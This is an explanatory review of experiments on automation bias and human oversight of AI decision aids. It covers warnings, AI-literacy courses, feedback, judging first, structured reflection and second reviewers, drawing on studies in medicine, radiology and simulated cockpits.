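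Across all groups, people who opened more profiles tended to choose better applicants. But the experiment suggests that a warning does not necessarily improve decisions by making people open more profiles. This may be because conscientious people both open more profiles and read them more carefully, while a warning may increase only the number opened.

### Courses in AI literacy

A course can teach much more than a warning can, such as what language models are good at, how they fail and how to question their answers. The EU's duty to support AI literacy presumably rests on the hope that this knowledge helps people use these systems better. Courses cost far more than a one-sentence warning, but there is less evidence that they help.

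*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

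Assessors scored the physicians' diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the physicians given wrong advice on the other three would have averaged about 62% on them, 23 points less than the group given sound advice. On the same assumption, their first-choice diagnosis would have been right in about 62% of those cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

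The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It cannot show what the course achieved, because everyone had taken it. Without the course, the physicians might have got 40% of those diagnoses right, or the same 62%. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. Physicians who received sound recommendations made the right first choice nine times out of ten, so they can't have rejected the advice very often, but this does not show whether the course had made them more or less sceptical.

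The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the same two-group design but lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover. A related trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of prompting physicians to be more careful, but all 72 participants had received AI training, so it did not compare trained with untrained physicians.

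*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with management consultants, compared people with and without training. The researchers designed one of the tasks, a business problem, so that GPT-4 would tend to give a wrong but convincing answer. To solve it, consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of those who worked without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 without training and about 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to working with it.

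The introduction mainly taught people how to get good results from GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about courses on catching errors. But it suggests a risk that people who have just learned to write good prompts will be more confident in the answers and use the tool for more of the work. Many workplace courses spend much of their time on prompts, and their organisers should not assume that people who get better at using the tool also get better at checking its answers.

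A course may work better if students can apply what they learn straight away. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Because the pilot combined the lecture and the exercise, it would be hard to tell which one caused any improvement.

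### Practising with an aid that fails

People may take a failure more seriously if they have experienced one. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During practice, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that these could occur. The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each person looked at before accepting it.

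Participants who had experienced failures checked more than those who had only heard about them, although their checking was still incomplete. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little. Practice with failures therefore looks promising, but the personnel experiment showed that checking more does not guarantee catching more errors. With 24 people and few wrong recommendations, the study also cannot measure precisely how often people catch errors. Its main measures, checking and commission errors, do not show whether people became more likely to reject correct diagnoses.

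In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a similar simulation to study how people's reliance changes with experience. The aid's failures affected people more than periods when it worked well. The researchers also identified several ways people come to follow a wrong recommendation. Some fail to check all the evidence, some see that it contradicts the aid but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in.

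Practice with failures probably helps most when people do not look at the evidence. It may also help people who discount contrary evidence, if they have learned that the aid can be wrong when it disagrees with the gauges. It is less clear how it would help people who open the right page but do not take in what it says, as many students in the prescribing experiment seem to have done. They might benefit more from practice in reading such pages.

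The timing of failures may also matter. Vicente and Matute kept wrong labels out of the first ten pictures because people who see an AI system fail early often become reluctant to follow it. The research they cite suggests that this reluctance can protect people from bad advice but can also put them off using a good system. Showing staff only failures during training may lead them to reject too many correct recommendations. Practice cases with both right and wrong recommendations would at least let the trainer measure catch rates and false alarm rates.

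### Feedback after each decision

Reviewers who never learn which recommendations were wrong have little chance to adjust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference feedback makes. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and gave a final answer to each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, right or wrong. Depending on the group, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. The fifth tested how far students still followed its advice. All the students had read that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically.

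In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The students were very unsure of their original answers to this question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so even an assistant that had been wrong all four times had some influence.

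Another 128 students went through the same procedure without feedback. The assistant persuaded about 90% of the students in every group, regardless of its record. The students had some sense of its mistakes, because those whose assistant had been consistently right said afterwards that it had been wrong less often than the other students said theirs had. But this impression did not affect what they did on the fifth question.

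In these two experiments, students were unsure about the last question and may have seen no reason to resist the assistant's argument. A third experiment, with 420 students, therefore ended with the question each student was most confident about among those they had answered correctly. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded to give up the right answer.

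| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students received feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback seems to have helped a lot when a student's assistant had been consistently wrong. With feedback, only 21% of these students gave up their correct answer, compared with 48% without it. But feedback appears to have harmed students whose assistant had been right, because they had learned to trust the assistant and then followed it when it was wrong. Each group had only 39 to 61 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear.

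Most organisations would not keep using an aid that was always wrong, so their reviewers are more like the students with the helpful assistant, who saw proof that it was reliable before it misled them. Feedback on every case would mostly confirm that the aid was right, which could make these reviewers less likely to catch the next error. Feedback focused on the errors they missed might work better, but these experiments did not test it separately.

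The experiments also suggest that students learned how far to trust the assistant rather than how to recognise a bad argument. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line recommendation. Far fewer of them followed it than students who had a conversation with the assistant, but feedback had a similar effect. The recommendation was followed by 25% of those for whom the assistant had been right and 6% of those for whom it had been wrong. These students saw no arguments, so they could only have learned how reliable the assistant was.

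On the fifth question of the first experiment, the assistant argued for the correct answer with about half of the students, which allows a direct comparison of right and wrong advice. Across all three groups, students rejected 18% of the assistant's false claims and 24% of its true ones. This gives a d′ of about −0.2, so students were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Those who had learned to distrust the assistant did no better than the others. They resembled Ben, the invented reviewer who catches more errors only because he rejects more of everything.

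Students were better at telling the assistant's true claims from its false ones on questions where they had started out confident. In their first conversations, before the assistant had any record, those who disagreed with it rejected 43% of its false claims and 16% of its true ones, a d′ of about 0.8. That is still modest, but it suggests that knowing the subject helps people judge an argument. It also fits the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists do. Some reviewers might therefore benefit more from a course in their own field than from one about AI, though none of these experiments tested that.

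Feedback at work is rarely as quick and clear as it was here. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. Even immediate feedback can mislead people, as it did the physicians who judged a new drug by their patients' recovery. To give reviewers useful feedback, an organisation needs cases with known answers, such as seeded errors.

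### How long do the effects last?

Almost nothing is known about how long the effects of training last. The cockpit, personnel and feedback experiments tested people in the same session as the training or warning. Vicente and Matute also studied people after they stopped using the AI system, but only for the next few minutes. The physicians had finished their course before the trial began, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so no one could measure the course's effect or how long it lasted.

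A warning may lose its effect quickly. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, which took about 13 minutes, participants followed more wrong labels in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning. The students who had read "20% wrong" followed wrong labels at a steady rate, possibly because a specific figure is easier to remember, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

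A reviewer in a real job may read one warning on her first day and then see hundreds of correct recommendations. Repeating the warning might help, but people tend to ignore messages they have seen many times, and the word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students even though it appeared with every instruction. Letting reviewers experience an occasional failure seems more promising, because in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, failures affected people more than good performance did. It is still unclear how often reviewers would need to see a failure, and how many sound recommendations they would then start to reject.

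## Do structured reflection and judging first help?

Recording a judgement before seeing the aid's advice only sometimes stops people from following wrong advice. In an online experiment about meals, procedures of this kind helped when the aid was wrong but made no difference overall. Veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the aid a little less, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians who listened to heart sounds did no better when they judged first, and by the end of the trial they seemed to be doing worse. Structured reflection has helped doctors diagnose difficult cases without software, but whether it helps them check an aid is much less certain.

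### What do the procedures ask people to do?

Normally, the doctor reading the CT scan sees the tool's score and the images together. If she judges first, she opens the images, records whether she sees a bleed and perhaps how sure she is, and only then sees the score, after which she can keep or change her answer. Judging first is meant to prevent her from anchoring on the score. It also shows her whether she and the tool disagree, which she might not realise if she hadn't formed her own view.

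A less strict option is to show the images at once and the score after a delay of, say, 30 seconds. The delay is meant to give the doctor time to form an opinion that she can compare with the score, but she could equally spend it on something else. With advice on demand, the score stays hidden until she asks for it. People who have asked for advice may be more interested in the reasons behind it and less inclined to resist it than if they had never wanted it. But a doctor who never asks loses the tool's help.

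In structured reflection, a doctor starts from a conclusion, either her own or the tool's. Suppose the tool's score suggests there is no bleed. She writes this down and lists the findings that support it (the patient is alert and most of the scan looks normal) and those that count against it (the pale strip). Then she names alternatives, such as a thin bleed, and goes through the evidence for each before she decides. The steps are meant to make her look for evidence she would otherwise overlook once an answer seemed good enough.

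These procedures draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick judgements based on rules of thumb from slower, deliberate reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each recommendation an AI system makes, and instead decide whether to follow it based on a general impression of the system's competence. Adding an explanation may not help, because people can take it as a further sign of competence without examining its content.

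### Better choices when the aid is wrong, but not overall

Buçinca and colleagues tested judging first, a 30-second delay and advice on demand with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four replacements with reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

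Each participant used two designs. Some designs showed the advice immediately, some used one of the three forcing procedures, and one had no aid.

| | No aid | Advice shown at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the aid's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
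| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the aid was wrong, seeing its advice at once lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing procedures reduced that loss by 19 points. People who used the procedures rejected about half of the wrong suggestions, up from about a third. But in half of those rejections, they removed a different wrong ingredient.

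The gain on these meals did not raise overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the aid was right. The published averages imply that, when it was right, they removed the right ingredient in about 67% of meals with a forcing procedure and 72% without one. This gives a d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of about 0.5 with the procedures and 0.2 without. The procedures therefore seem to have made people a little better at judging the advice, as well as more willing to reject it. These are rough estimates from group averages, and people who had to request the advice may sometimes have answered without looking at it.

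On the same figures, the procedures would raise overall accuracy only if the aid were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. Most organisations would not keep an aid that was wrong so often, though they might still want the procedures where a missed error would have serious consequences.

The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer writing down an answer to waiting 30 seconds. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because only a few dozen people used each procedure.

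Buçinca and colleagues also report that when the aid was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted least and least wanted to use. On average, though, the dislike was mild. People rated the forcing procedures as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared at once), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were often small and not significant. The dislike was clearest among people with a high "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking.

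People who enjoy thinking more seemed to benefit most. When the aid was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy thinking less, it rose from 3% to about 6%. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing procedures could widen the gap between the two groups. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups may therefore differ less in spotting the aid's error than in working out the best answer afterwards.

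### Radiologists who judged first

The people choosing ingredients online had little at stake and no special knowledge. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) instead tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked it with a red triangle if the estimate was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

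When the system marked a finding, radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported it in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The mark's influence is clearest for findings the system estimated at close to the 60% line. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, although the system's estimates for the two sets were almost the same. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%, respectively.

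Judging first reduced the influence of the system's advice but did not make decisions much better. The most reliable comparison covers findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the researchers defined the correct answer by a majority vote of other radiologists. When the system was wrong about these findings, people who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for people who saw the advice from the start. When the system was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. The study had so few radiologists that chance could explain both gaps. If the gaps are real, judging first would improve accuracy only if the system was wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

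The radiologists who judged first hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and when they had disagreed with the system, they changed their minds only about 5% of the time. This may be why judging first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who judged first found the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt that it slowed them down. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tend not to revisit a finished analysis because doing so takes effort.

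Radiologists who saw the system's advice from the start also seemed to take disagreement more seriously. When they found something critical that the system had not marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% among those who judged first. If a hospital has its doctors judge first so that disagreements prompt a closer look, the doctors may therefore stand by their first answers instead.

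The order of advice made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. The two groups reported the critical findings that the system marked at similar rates (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may already check carefully for dangerous conditions whatever the system shows. If so, judging first would mostly change less important decisions.

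Earlier research on judging first, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, is also mixed. Green and Chen found that it slightly improved predictions, while another experiment by Fogliato found no effect. The puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues supported judging first more strongly, especially under time pressure.

A much larger 2026 study also found that advice had more influence when it came first. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes experiments in which 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's university department, both groups deferred more to the system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.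 Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model explained the recommendation.

The physicians' greater deference does not prove that they missed more errors. Columbia DBMI also reports that their accuracy held steady when the system gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but it does not break this result down by when they saw the advice. Members of the public were easier to mislead. With a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by about 13% when the system was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the system's errors. So the case for judging first rests here on people's tendency to defer, and it is unknown how many more errors they would catch, if any.

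### Heart sounds and a failing aid

The most direct test of whether judging first helps people oversee a failing system gave a discouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants, described in the paper as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw two pictures of the sound alongside it.

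The researchers told everyone that an AI system had been 96% accurate in tests. They set its recommendations to be right for 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. In the last block, they also showed pictures from a different recording than the one playing, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation just before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation. They could then listen again and change their answer. After every fifth recording, everyone rated how much they trusted the system.

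Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time, and those who judged first were right 52% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. Because there were two possible answers and the system was always wrong, each group's accuracy was also the share of wrong recommendations it rejected.

The 12.5-point gap in the last block is not strong evidence that judging first does harm. The groups' results diverged over the four blocks by more than chance would readily explain, but individual scores in the last block varied so widely that a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. Across the whole trial, the two groups performed about equally well. The trial is evidence against the large benefit the researchers had expected from judging first.

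Few participants realised that the system was failing. When they described the experiment afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable (three from each group). When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable (10 who had seen the recommendation first and 8 who had judged first). Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

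The judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the recommendations did not significantly decline over the four blocks, so these people could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. Their accuracy dropped after they saw the recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so anyone who switched to the system's answer gave up a correct one.

Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, although the answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's reported accuracy led people to question themselves rather than the system. This was reasonable given what they had been told. If a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the system's, she should expect the system to be right in about 86% of their disagreements. She would therefore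 do well to defer to it when they disagree.

The physician should have been alarmed by how often the system disagreed with her. A system that was 96% accurate would contradict her on about 2 recordings in 10, while one that was always wrong would contradict her on 8. Judging first makes each disagreement visible, but the procedure did not include counting them. It also included no feedback on the correct diagnosis, so a physician could take a run of disagreements to mean that she was mishearing the recordings. A running tally might have helped her, though the trial did not test one.

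Other features of the trial may have contributed. In the last block, the system was always wrong and the pictures did not match the sound, and Schlicker and colleagues cannot say which mattered more. The mismatch did not worsen people's first answers, but it may have made them less willing to defend those answers. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the judge-first group made twice as many judgements, so they may have been more tired by the end.

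Differences in experience may explain why these participants deferred when the veterinary radiologists did not. Giving a first answer may protect people little if they have little confidence in it. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing something close to their daily work. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound trial reported no professional experience, and on average they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling. Experience did not clearly affect results within that trial, but only 11 of its participants were experienced doctors.

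### Monitoring yourself and monitoring the system

Schlicker's trial recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while they decided whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. In the main experiment, 47 medical students and newly qualified doctors each diagnosed three patients from a CT image. For the first patient, they had only the image. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and a recommendation from an AI system, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. They had heard that the system was 90% accurate. The image and the table always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

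Participants were right 77% of the time without the aid, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice on the screen, 36 initially had the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis. The other eight started with the same wrong diagnosis as the system. Judging first would not have alerted them to the error, because the system agreed with them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues found this kind of false confirmation among pathologists.

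Jussupow and colleagues distinguish two ways physicians monitor a decision. In self-monitoring, a physician assesses her own reasoning, for instance by asking how sure she is, which findings led her to the diagnosis and whether she has overlooked any. In system-monitoring, she assesses the aid, and might ask how reliable it is or what in the scan could have led to its answer. Both can be superficial. For example, she might think "I'm no expert" or "it has learned from thousands of scans", neither of which is about the patient's lungs.

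One participant correctly concluded that a patient had COPD, then saw that the system disagreed. She wondered aloud how accurate she and the system were, said she would normally ask an expert, and changed her diagnosis without looking at the scan again. She had evaluated both herself and the system, but only by comparing how much she trusted each in general. Participants who followed the system in this way had the lowest confidence in their final answers of any group.

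Others went back to the evidence but examined only one side. Some retraced the steps that had led to their own diagnosis and ignored anything that might support the system, while others looked for ways the system could be right. One of the latter reasoned carefully, but with the aim of making the evidence fit the advice. He had found several signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that let him agree with the system's "no COPD".

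People can reject wrong advice for poor reasons. One participant did so because she thought a single measurement in the table was odd and might have confused the system, but the measurement was consistent with the right diagnosis. She was confident and satisfied with her decision. An experimenter who counted only final answers would have recorded a caught error, but she might have explained away correct advice just as easily.

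The most thorough participants examined both their own reasoning and the system's. One avoided looking at the recommendation until she had formed a view. When it disagreed with her, she went through the whole scan again, considered what might support the system's answer and found that the lungs still looked abnormal. Jussupow and colleagues report that this approach usually led to accurate decisions, whether the advice was right or wrong. But they did not assign anyone to use it, so the physicians who did may have been better at diagnosis to begin with. Thinking aloud may also have made everyone more reflective than usual.

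In a second experiment, another 21 novices saw the recommendation only after seeing the image and the measurements. Their accuracy with wrong advice did not differ significantly from that of the main group. Fewer of them based their diagnosis on the recommendation, but more dismissed it without considering it. Experienced radiologists, most of whom also saw the advice last, often dismissed it too, even when it was right. Judging first therefore had a clearer effect on how people made mistakes than on how many they made. It gives physicians their own opinion but no method for re-examining it fairly when the system's recommendation differs.

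### Can structured reflection fill the gap?

Structured reflection might add to judging first because it gives people a way to check a doubtful conclusion. Most of the evidence for it comes from doctors working without a decision aid. Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study how doctors reason, developed a procedure in which a doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it and any she would expect but that are absent. She then does the same for alternative diagnoses and ranks them.

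In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte asked residents in internal medicine to diagnose some written cases quickly and others with this kind of reflection. Reflection improved their diagnoses of complex and unusual cases but not of routine ones. In a later experiment, *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2010), Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues gave residents cases that resembled ones they had just seen but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents often gave the earlier diagnosis when they answered quickly, and reflection then corrected some of these errors. Part of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time.

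*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies of ways to improve doctors' reasoning. It found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful, though only a handful of the studies tested it. Hospitals also use simpler procedures, such as checklists and a "diagnostic time-out", in which doctors pause to reconsider. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which procedures used at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did.

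Some of this probably carries over to checking a decision aid. The residents who were misled by a resemblance had a plausible answer in mind and stopped looking, and a reviewer who sees a plausible recommendation may do the same. Listing the evidence against the recommendation would also have been useful to the participant who changed COPD to emphysema. He had already noticed several signs that contradicted the system, and he would at least have had to write them down next to the diagnosis he was about to give.

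But an aid could also make reflection less effective. A doctor who works alone has to find her own reasons for a diagnosis. With a language model, she can copy the supporting evidence from the model's explanation, and her list will look convincing even if the explanation is wrong. Members of the public in Xu's experiments did worst when a fluent explanation accompanied wrong advice. A reflection form should therefore accept only evidence that does not come from the aid, such as a finding in the scan or an entry in the patient's record.

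It is also harder to choose the cases that deserve reflection. Reviewers can't spend ten minutes listing evidence for every recommendation, and the results for routine cases suggest that the time would often be wasted. Reflecting only on cases that seem difficult could miss errors, because an aid can be wrong about a case that looks routine to the reviewer, and its confident recommendation may make it look routine. Disagreement between the reviewer's first answer and the aid's recommendation is a more useful trigger, which is a reason to combine judging first with reflection. This combination would still miss cases in which the reviewer and the aid make the same mistake.

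Asking people to think carefully is not enough. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many students gave in to the assistant even though they had been asked to think carefully and had judged first. They had no set steps to follow, and during the conversation they mostly heard the assistant's side of the argument.

### When can reflection expose an error?

Reflection can work only if the reviewer has, or can get, evidence that exposes the error. In the COPD experiment, the evidence was on the screen, and a participant who went through it with an open mind could discover that the system was wrong. In the prescribing experiment, requiring students to write down the relevant information from the drug reference before accepting an alert might have helped those who never opened the reference, and perhaps some who read it without taking it in.

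Former employees said that Cigna's doctors did not see patients' records. If so, the doctors had nothing to base a first judgement on. The people who checked the web agent's ticket prices could not have found the right price by reflecting on its steps alone. In such cases, more thought can do harm if rereading the same incomplete information makes the reviewer more confident.

People also need enough knowledge to interpret the evidence they list. Carefully listing the pale strip on a CT scan doesn't help someone who cannot tell blood from an artefact, but she can still make progress if the procedure lets her order another scan or call a radiologist. In the COPD experiment, half of the participants who deferred to the system on trust alone said they would have liked to ask a human expert, which the experiment did not allow.

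The heart-sound trial shows that good evidence may not be enough. Participants had heard the recordings and often classified them correctly, but they had no independent way to check whether they or the system was right. With a real patient, another test, such as an ultrasound of the heart, could have settled the disagreement. Without one, reflection may just give a physician who disagrees with the system more time to doubt herself, because she has only her own opinion to set against a system that is supposedly 96% accurate.

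None of these experiments varied the available evidence while keeping the procedure the same, so the importance of that evidence is an inference from comparing different studies. It does suggest that, before adopting a reflection form, an organisation should list the kinds of error the aid is likely to make and name a document, measurement or person that would reveal each one. The reviewer should be able to consult that source before signing. If nobody can name a source for a kind of error, the form will add time to each case without giving the reviewer a better way to catch it.

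## Do second reviewers and shared responsibility help?

A second reviewer catches some errors that the first missed, but usually fewer than if their mistakes were independent, because people looking at the same case tend to miss the same things. In a simulated cockpit, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. Second checks seem to work better when each person judges without seeing the other's verdict. Making people answerable for their accuracy has reduced errors in some experiments but not in others. Ratings from other language models helped physicians in one recent trial, though it is unclear what happens when those ratings are wrong.

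### How much can a second check add?

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an aid's errors and passes every case she accepts to an equally good colleague. If his misses have nothing to do with hers, he catches half of what she missed, and together they catch 50% + 25% = 75%. But the errors she missed are probably harder than average. If he catches only a fifth of them, the pair catches 50% + 10% = 60%. In general, a pair catches

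a + (1 − a) × b

where a is the first reviewer's catch rate and b is the share of her misses that the second reviewer catches. A manager can't learn b from how well the second reviewer does on ordinary cases.

A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct recommendations, and either can reject a recommendation alone, together they reject 19% of them.

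| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Two reviewers, unrelated misses | 75% | 19% | 1.55 |
| Two reviewers, the colleague catches a fifth of her misses | 60% | 19% | 1.13 |

When two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the pair catches more errors than one reviewer but is worse at telling right advice from wrong. The first reviewer could also catch 60% of errors by becoming stricter, and she would wrongly reject about 15% of correct recommendations, compared with 19% for the pair. In this example, adding a second reviewer has no advantage over instructing the first to be stricter.

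An organisation can reduce false alarms by sending disagreements between two reviewers to a third person. However, an error that both reviewers miss never reaches the third person.

### Why do two people miss the same error?

Suppose a second doctor checks the CT scan with the thin bleed. If both doctors see the tool's low score before the images, it may mislead them both. Even without the tool, they would both miss a bleed too faint to show up on the images, and another scan would help more than another doctor. If the second doctor also knows that his colleague has cleared the scan, he has to contradict a person as well as the software to report a bleed. Each doctor may also look less carefully because the other is checking too.

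Psychologists call this last effect social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews several examples from double checks. In a simulated chemical plant, partners checked automated decisions so much less than people working alone that the number of decisions checked by at least one partner was not significantly higher than the number checked by a single person. In another experiment, people checking a document that someone else had already reviewed spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

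The document experiment suggests that a good first reviewer may make the second one less careful. A lighter check could still be a sensible use of the second person's time if few errors remain, but the organisation shouldn't then count on it as a full second review.

### Two-person crews in a simulated cockpit

In the experiment on instructions, Skitka also compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students who worked alone, to test whether a second person helps. In each crew, the "pilot" steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to watch the gauges and the map, and also did two-digit multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenter told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

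Crews and solo students did not differ significantly in how many unannounced events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If crew members had missed events independently at that rate, both would have missed only about 10% of the events, or 0.6 of the six. If one member's objection had been enough to stop a crew from following a wrong instruction, crews would have followed about 1.8 of the six. With 48 crews and 48 solo students, differences that large should have been visible.

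The experiment doesn't show why the co-pilots failed to help. Skitka discusses social loafing and cites a study in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But the co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, and they couldn't press the buttons themselves. A co-pilot who saw a gauge enter the red zone had ten seconds to tell the pilot before the gauge returned to normal. If the co-pilot kept quiet or spoke too late, it counted as a miss, just as if nobody had noticed.

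Professional crews have more practice at dividing tasks and speaking up, so they might do better. A companion study at NASA found that crews of trained pilots made such errors too, but it included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

### Does hiding the first verdict help?

Cymek's own experiments tested double checks with and without showing the second person the first person's findings. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them.

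When partners could not see each other's marks, Cymek found no sign of social loafing. The first members of the pairs found about 50% of the letters and the second members about 46%. Together they found 70.9%, close to the figure of about 73% expected if their misses had been independent. People who worked alone found 39.8%.

This result is probably about as good as a second check can be. Several people found each letter, so all of them were visible, and people presumably often missed one because their attention lapsed briefly. There was no decision aid to mislead both partners in the same way. Pairs made more false alarms than people working alone (3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6) and spent nearly twice as much combined time on each image. Since no solo group had double the time, the experiment can't show whether adding a second person is better than giving the first person more time.

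In the other experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek scripted these marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the images and absent for the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but they did not find significantly fewer of the nine unmarked letters, and they made fewer false alarms. With about 20 people in each group and only nine letters, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in detection.

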